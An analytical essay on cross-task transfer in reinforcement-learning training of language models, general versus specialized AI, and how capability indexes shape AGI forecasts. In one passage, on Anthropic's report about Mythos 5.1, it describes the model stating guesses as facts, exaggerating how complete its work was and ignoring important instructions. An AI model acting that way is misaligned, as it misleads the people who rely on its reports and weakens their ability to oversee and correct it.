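Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for more than a century. Krakauer recalls a third possibility from that debate, in which each test draws on many small skills and different tests share some of them. Scores would then rise together without a single ability causing it, and training on one task would help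 another only to the extent that the two share skills.

The second component in Epoch's analysis is some evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and simulated office work but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one involving images, while Google's models did the reverse. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch does not regard it as strong evidence.

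Researchers need experiments, rather than correlations, to find out whether skills carry over. They can train a model on only one subject and measure how its scores on the others change.

### Two experiments with different answers

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The models gained an average of 2.9 percentage points on tests from the subjects they had trained on, but lost an average of 3.2 on other tests. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on code gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 on both.

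Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained three copies on 40,000 questions each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions that required knowledge of other subjects. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average score on all other tests by 1.8 points. Programming scores rose, but scores on the tests of medical, legal and financial knowledge fell. Programming training also lowered scores on those knowledge tests.

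Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. But this does not easily explain one of their results, in which the copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics and got worse at knowledge questions.

Part of the problem may be that some of the tests measured whether answers were in the required form. In the comparison of existing models, one model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% after training on finance. Every PubMedQA answer is yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score about 33%. A model that scores 3% is probably failing to answer in the required form, so we can infer little about its medical reasoning from the drop to 1.3%.

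*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion after comparing more than 20 models. It found that the training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) often lost some.

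To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in both ways. The supervised version imitated correct solutions from a larger model. The reinforcement learning version produced its own solutions and received feedback only on whether the answers were right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
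|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The model's internal activity and next-token probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens solutions that the model already produces, while supervised training pushes it towards text that another model wrote. The words whose probabilities rose most under reinforcement learning were mainly logical ones such as "but" and "so". Supervised training also raised the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

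### Where the two experiments agree

The results of Huan and colleagues look less general when broken down by test. The researchers measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tests, this gives about 80%, but nearly nine tenths of the gain on those tests comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Supervised training raised the score slightly more, to 68.6, so much of the increase may come from learning how to answer this kind of question at all.

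On the remaining reasoning tests, reinforcement learning added 15.1 points in graduate-level science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 on HeadQA, a medical exam. This is close to Hu and colleagues' finding that practice at mathematics helps with code but does little for medicine.

The studies still disagree about whether the training harms other abilities, most likely because they started from different models. Huan and colleagues used a raw pretrained model, which had never learned to answer questions properly, so almost any practice could improve its scores on many tests. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had gained most of these general benefits before the experiment began. Model size may matter too, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more on their training subjects without a matching improvement on other tasks.

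Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained one copy of a raw 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. They gave the second copy no correct answers and instead used a reward model to score how good each response seemed. The two copies improved almost equally at both mathematics and coding. On one mathematics test, scores rose from 71.6% to 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics and 79.2% for the copy trained on chat. In coding, scores rose from 58.5% to 82.9% and 82.3%, respectively.

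If training on chat improves a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does, the shared gain must come from something that both kinds of training teach. The share of mathematics problems with reasoning errors fell from 27% to about 20% in both copies of the model, so the gain was more than tidier presentation. Most of it came from the first 1,000 requests, which suggests that it is a one-time benefit of learning to use what the model already learned in pretraining.

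Mathematics training improved conversation, but less than chat training did. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, the original model won 4% of comparisons. Mathematics training raised this to 30%, and chat training raised it to 61%.

### What transfers after the easy gains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) avoids the problem of the raw starting model by using another 4-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 14 million example responses. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning in one subject at a time, or in five subjects together.

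| Test | Before | Mathematics only | Coding only | Tool use only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, coding | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| BFCL v3, tool use | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

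Training on mathematics raised the science score by almost 16 points, compared with 11 points from training on science. Mathematics training left tool use and instruction following almost unchanged. Training on tool use improved coding by seven points, but training on coding did not improve tool use. Transfer therefore depends on which two tasks are involved and which of them is trained. This pattern fits the idea of overlapping skills better than the idea of a single ability.

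Training in all five subjects together did little harm to performance in any of them. It gave similar results to training five specialists and combining them, and took only 58% as many GPU-hours. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also mixed subjects, training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems in six subjects. The models scored 7.3% and 7.8% higher than the best open models trained by reinforcement learning. A company can therefore get a broad model by training on many subjects, even if no one subject improves all the others.

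### Evidence from larger models

Frontier models are far larger than these and train in thousands of environments. The nearest public evidence comes from large open-weight models.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports an experiment with a 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used software to create 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools, tasks and automatic checker. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a restaurant, under a budget that depended on the price of the hotel. Reinforcement learning in these environments alone improved the model on tool-use benchmarks whose tools it had never practised with, while reinforcement learning on only coding and web search did not. This matches the small-model result that training on coding does not carry over to tool use. It also shows that practice with a wide variety of tools can prepare a model for unfamiliar ones.

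Xiaomi found that skills learned from code carried over more widely. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning in about 120,000 programming environments also improved a 309-billion-parameter model at mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. The model edited files, ran commands and reacted to the results over long tasks, so it may have learned more than programming. Neither company tested why their results differed.

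*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training agents in one setting greatly improves their performance there but often lowers it in unfamiliar settings.

The most direct test of transfer to a different kind of work comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work with typed commands, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a difference of only two or three tasks.

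The model's working habits had changed. It ran a formal test in 73% of its software attempts, up from 38%, and added 112 lines of code on average instead of 416. Checking one's work helps with both spreadsheets and programs, so it is plausibly a general skill. But before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up these habits from Kimi, which would make the result distillation as much as transfer.

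In a later Surge AI experiment, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter coding model with reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks, without an imitation stage. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks, including four released after Surge had collected the training tasks. Its score on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where jobs can take many hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one, although its training had included no tasks that long.

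Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, it was better at covering every requirement and not breaking what already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. The experiment covers only coding, so it cannot show whether the same training would help with other work, such as finishing a legal brief.

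### How far this applies to frontier models

The small experiments could understate how well skills carry over in the most advanced models. A model that practises only mathematics can succeed with habits that work only there, but one that practises in thousands of different environments has more to gain from habits that work in most of them, such as checking the result before stopping. DeepSeek's experiment supports this.

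Results from small models could also overstate how much skills carry over. Much of the transfer in small models comes from teaching a raw model to reason and answer properly, which frontier models learned long ago. The remaining weaknesses of frontier models may be more specific, in which case further practice in one subject would help less with the others.

Developers do not seem to rely on skills carrying over from one area to another. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, then used their outputs to train DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 12 specialists. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says frontier developers often work this way because training a model in several areas at once can cause interference between them. Xiaomi calls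 this the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. Its combined model beat the best specialist or came within a point of it on 10 of 12 tests, but fell 3.9 points short in creative writing and 6.3 points short in web research.

A company's decision to train twelve specialists suggests that practice in mathematics and code is not enough to improve everything. It does not prove that skills fail to transfer, because training specialists also lets teams work in parallel and tune each reward separately.

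When a frontier model gets better at a task, outsiders cannot tell whether skills carried over from other training or the company added training environments for that task. A company could test this by leaving one subject, such as accounting, out of a training run, but the leading companies do not appear to have published such an experiment.

Users may hardly notice whether skills carry over as long as companies can afford to train models on every kind of task. Epoch AI quotes the technologist Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means training on so many kinds of task that hardly anything is new to the model. Epoch sees no limit in principle, but in practice developers must pay for every improvement on every benchmark. A fall in investment would then slow progress most in subjects that are expensive to teach and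 share few skills with mathematics and code.

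## Whether work towards AGI needs general capability or task-specific fit

If companies have to pay for every kind of task a model learns, they could save money by choosing a few tasks and training a separate model for each. Whether this would bring AGI closer depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether general intelligence exists at all, whether one general model beats several specialized ones, and which abilities matter most on the way to AGI. The answers are largely independent, so someone can think that general intelligence doesn't exist and still buy a general model because it does the job for less money.

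### The argument against general intelligence

LeCun, who thinks language models lack a world model, also rejects the goal of AGI. He is one of the four people behind a detailed case against it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. Human intelligence is specialized. Evolution made people good at what kept them alive, such as moving around and recognizing objects. They think of themselves as general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but a program that plays far better is not hard to write.
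2. No system can be good at everything. The "no free lunch" theorem rules out a learning method that is best for every problem, and a system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.
3. The usual definitions of AGI therefore fail. A system that could do anything computable is impossible, and a system that could do whatever humans can do would not be general.
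4. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, as people are. When resources are limited, a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.
5. AI research should therefore aim at "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of progress would be how quickly a system learns something new.

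Hassabis had already answered the first two steps in December 2025, after LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A universal intelligence would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and foundation models come close to this. He accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but he is more impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build a 747.

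Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, regardless of what they could do without those limits. That is true, but Hassabis had already conceded most of it. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are not the best possible chess players, but they don't show that people lack generality, which is about how many different things a system can learn. A system can learn many things without being the best at any of them.

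The proposed replacement for AGI is also very broad. Most people would call a system AGI if it could learn to beat people at any human task, so much of the dispute is about the name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when they define a field's goal, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them. They also object to OpenAI's definition because nobody can test whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" when the list of tasks keeps growing. But their own definition has the same fault. Measuring how fast a system learns useful tasks also requires a list of useful tasks, and they leave "utility" undefined.

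### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for optimization the next year. In the learning version, any two methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

Suppose objects have three features, each present or absent, and a learner must work out which objects count as "good". There are eight kinds of object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner sees the correct answers for three kinds and has to predict the other five. Whatever answers it sees, 32 rules still fit. For each unseen kind, half of those rules give "good" and half give "bad", so every method is right 50% of the time on average across those rules.

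Now suppose that only one feature matters in any real task. This leaves six rules, since the feature could be any of the three and could make an object either good or bad. Three well-chosen examples are enough to tell these rules apart. A learner that assumes only one feature matters will then get every remaining answer right under all six rules. The theorem still holds, because the learner's average on the other 250 rules falls to 48.8%, but this doesn't matter if those rules never occur.

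Real tasks share this kind of structure. Objects mostly stay where people put them, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works in accounting and in physics. The theorem is therefore compatible with a single method that learns everything people care about. It rules out only a method that would also work in worlds with no regularities, where specialized methods couldn't learn anything either.

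The argument about finite energy does not depend on the theorem, and it is more relevant to companies. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of training, and 6 of those units teach skills that all ten tasks need, such as reading. Ten specialists need 100 units in total, while one general model needs 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. If the tasks shared nothing, the general model would also need 100 units, and if training on one task made it worse at another, it could need more. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when they share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Both effects appeared in the training experiments on open-weight models.

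They also count the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model as specialization, which makes their prediction hard to test. If a large general model beat the best specialist at the specialist's task, they could say that the general model had specialized internally. They may be right about how such a model works, but a company deciding whether to build one model or ten would still have reason to build one.

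### General and specialized models compared

Finance provided an early comparison of specialized and general models. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model. Slightly more than half of its training text was financial, much of it from the company's own archives. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with GPT-4's. On a test of questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, places and organizations. The comparison shows that good private data may not make up for a much weaker foundation model. It does not show that a general model would do better with equal training compute, because GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times more by outside estimates.

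The results of specialised and general systems were closer at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

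Task-specific fit still helped, because Google DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. A specialized system from the company Harmonic also solved five problems that year, with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone who needs certainty may prefer these to equally good proofs in English. But general models kept improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and the model also operates computers and writes software.

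Predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins is the strongest case for specialized AI, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their example. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved the accuracy of these predictions with a network designed for the task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that must also fold laundry would predict protein structures less well than AlphaFold. They think this is consistent with Sutton's Bitter Lesson, because a developer can need less and less knowledge of proteins and still benefit from training a system only on proteins.

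AlphaFold works on data that has little in common with conversation, so a general model's other skills help less there than in finance. Those skills can still help elsewhere in biology. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, asking which would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, the model did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on protein sequences. This was a weak baseline, since an expert would have adapted ESM-2 to the task, and predicting whether a shell will assemble is a different problem from predicting its structure.

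A general model can also build specialized models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level guidance from people, trained a model that outperformed a 100-times-larger one recently published in *Science*. If this becomes common, companies will still use specialized models for many tasks, but they will first need a good general model to build good specialized ones.

### Companies that train models for single tasks

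Some people expect the AI industry to turn to specialised models for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning reliably improves a model on the tasks it is trained on, but it is uncertain how much the model will improve on other tasks. A company could therefore collect data for one task, train an existing language model on it and sell the result. A small model is cheaper to run, and competitors cannot easily copy a private dataset.

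The usual reply is that a general developer can buy the same data, or the company that owns it, and add it to a model that is already good at everything else. Large models have room for many skills, so on this view adding one mainly takes staff time that could have gone into another. Customers also have problems that involve more than one task. A firm might ask why its payroll costs rose, and if half of the explanation is in its accounts and half in a faulty program, an accounting model and a programming model could each find nothing wrong.

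Small models are better candidates for specialization because they have less capacity, so learning one skill is more likely to displace another. Specialization also makes more financial sense at high volume. Suppose a specialist model costs $500,000 to build and one cent per use, while a general model costs five cents per use. The specialist pays for itself after 12.5 million uses. If the general model's price falls to two cents, the break-even point rises to 50 million, so a company that builds a specialist is betting that general models won't get cheaper too quickly.

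A specialized model has the best chance against a general one when its owner has data that nobody else can buy, when customers repeat the same narrow task millions of times, or when they need output in a strict format that a program can check. A general model has the advantage when the task draws on skills that many other tasks also need, or when users cannot say in advance what they will ask. Most office work and most research are of this second kind.

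### Whether coding matters more than breadth

Even a general model is better at some things than others, and a company has to decide which to improve first. People who expect AI to speed up its own development would put coding and AI research first, because a model that did this work well could help develop the missing abilities. Todd considers agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming job by itself, more important than mathematics for starting this cycle of self-improvement.

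Those who favor breadth can point out that research requires much more than code. In METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, included in Anthropic's report on the model, it did especially well at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. It did worse than experts at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR thinks these skills matter more in real AI research, where feedback is often rare and expensive, and researchers must predict which experiments will be worth running.

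Anthropic reports that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It listed few shortcomings in programming ability. Anthropic staff credited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with several major research contributions. The company followed up and found that each was real but smaller or different than it had first seemed. In some cases, Mythos Preview had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

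In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell raises the further problem of organizing the work. Even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody could divide the research among them and combine the results, which would take more than excellent coding.

The evidence supports Todd's priority as long as people supply the judgement. But a loop that runs without people would need those other abilities too, so a broad range of abilities becomes more important as the loop depends less on people.

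A third view is that the market should decide. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a 206-task test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and AI research. They leave out government and real estate because they expect AI's impact to be very uneven, and many tasks are not worth the price of a top model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering, though someone who cared mainly about the feedback loop might have ranked it lower.

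### What each index rewards

Epoch's index and Anthropic's AECI use the same basic formula but different tests. Anthropic combined Epoch's public data with its own results, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the indexes differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic work, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top of the scale.

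Some indirect evidence supports this guess. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, found that AECI scores predict METR's time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 for the capability scores behind Epoch's index. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so we would expect an index with more coding in it to match the time horizons more closely. But the two studies used different models, and any two measures that rise steadily over time will match fairly well.

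Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It uses the tests its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this creates a selection effect. A company is likely to track the abilities it is trying to improve, so its index may show faster progress than an outsider's would. Claude's strengths fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than their general scores predicted, though by Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics was less than a point.

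OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee reports that it led Epoch's general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, where OpenAI had described it as state of the art, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, found the two models tied both overall and in coding, with Astra costing about 60% as much for coding. Gaps of two or three points are within the usual margin of error, so these results do not settle which model is the better programmer, but they show that the choice of tests can decide which company appears to be ahead.

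### How the choice changes a forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks AI will be able to do most AI research when the best model reaches 180 on Epoch AI's scale. The table extends Epoch's trend of 14 points a year from the September 2026 scores.

| Scores used | Best model | Score | Months to reach 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 12 |
| Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 170 | 9 |
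| Software engineering | Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 11 |

The dates differ by only three months, partly because of how Epoch calculates the scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each subject's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The subject scores can therefore reveal a sudden jump in one subject, or a company that is unusually good at it, but not whether coding has been improving faster than mathematics for years, which is what the forecaster most needs to know.

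Sudden jumps can look very different from one index to another. When Epoch AI combined only cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's broader index, the company later put the model 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's general index, but a reader of Todd's article pointed out that those estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so they were not a separate measurement. The more likely reason for the difference is that they compared the model with the whole industry's trend instead of Anthropic's own. Anthropic had been behind, so by catching up it could get well ahead of its own trend without getting ahead of the industry's.

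Forecasters also have to decide whether such a jump starts a faster trend. In April 2026 Anthropic calculated that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it put the bend in the trend line. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it thought the jump was probably a one-off and that progress had returned to its old pace. METR's October assessment, which included unreleased models, again found a pace about 1.9 times the old one. If a goal was three years away on the old trend, a single five-month jump would leave 31 months, a pace 1.86 times as fast would leave about 19, and a pace 4.3 times as fast would leave just over eight.

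Points on Epoch's and Anthropic's scales are not interchangeable, so Epoch's rate of 14 points a year doesn't apply to Anthropic's scores. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5 a score of 159.5, with a 95% range of 156 to 165. Its December record gives Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, a score of 169.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 in both, so the gap between the two models is about a third larger in the December record. A change in the scale's unit could explain this without any change in the model's capability.

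The choice between coding and breadth matters most when one necessary ability is far behind the others. Suppose AI will match the best human programmers in 11 months but, at the present pace, will take 36 months to match researchers' judgement. If AGI needs only coding, it is 11 months away. If it needs both abilities and better coding doesn't speed up the rest, it is 36 months away. If AI programmers double the pace of all further progress from month 11, the remaining 25 months shrink to 12.5, and AGI is about two years away.
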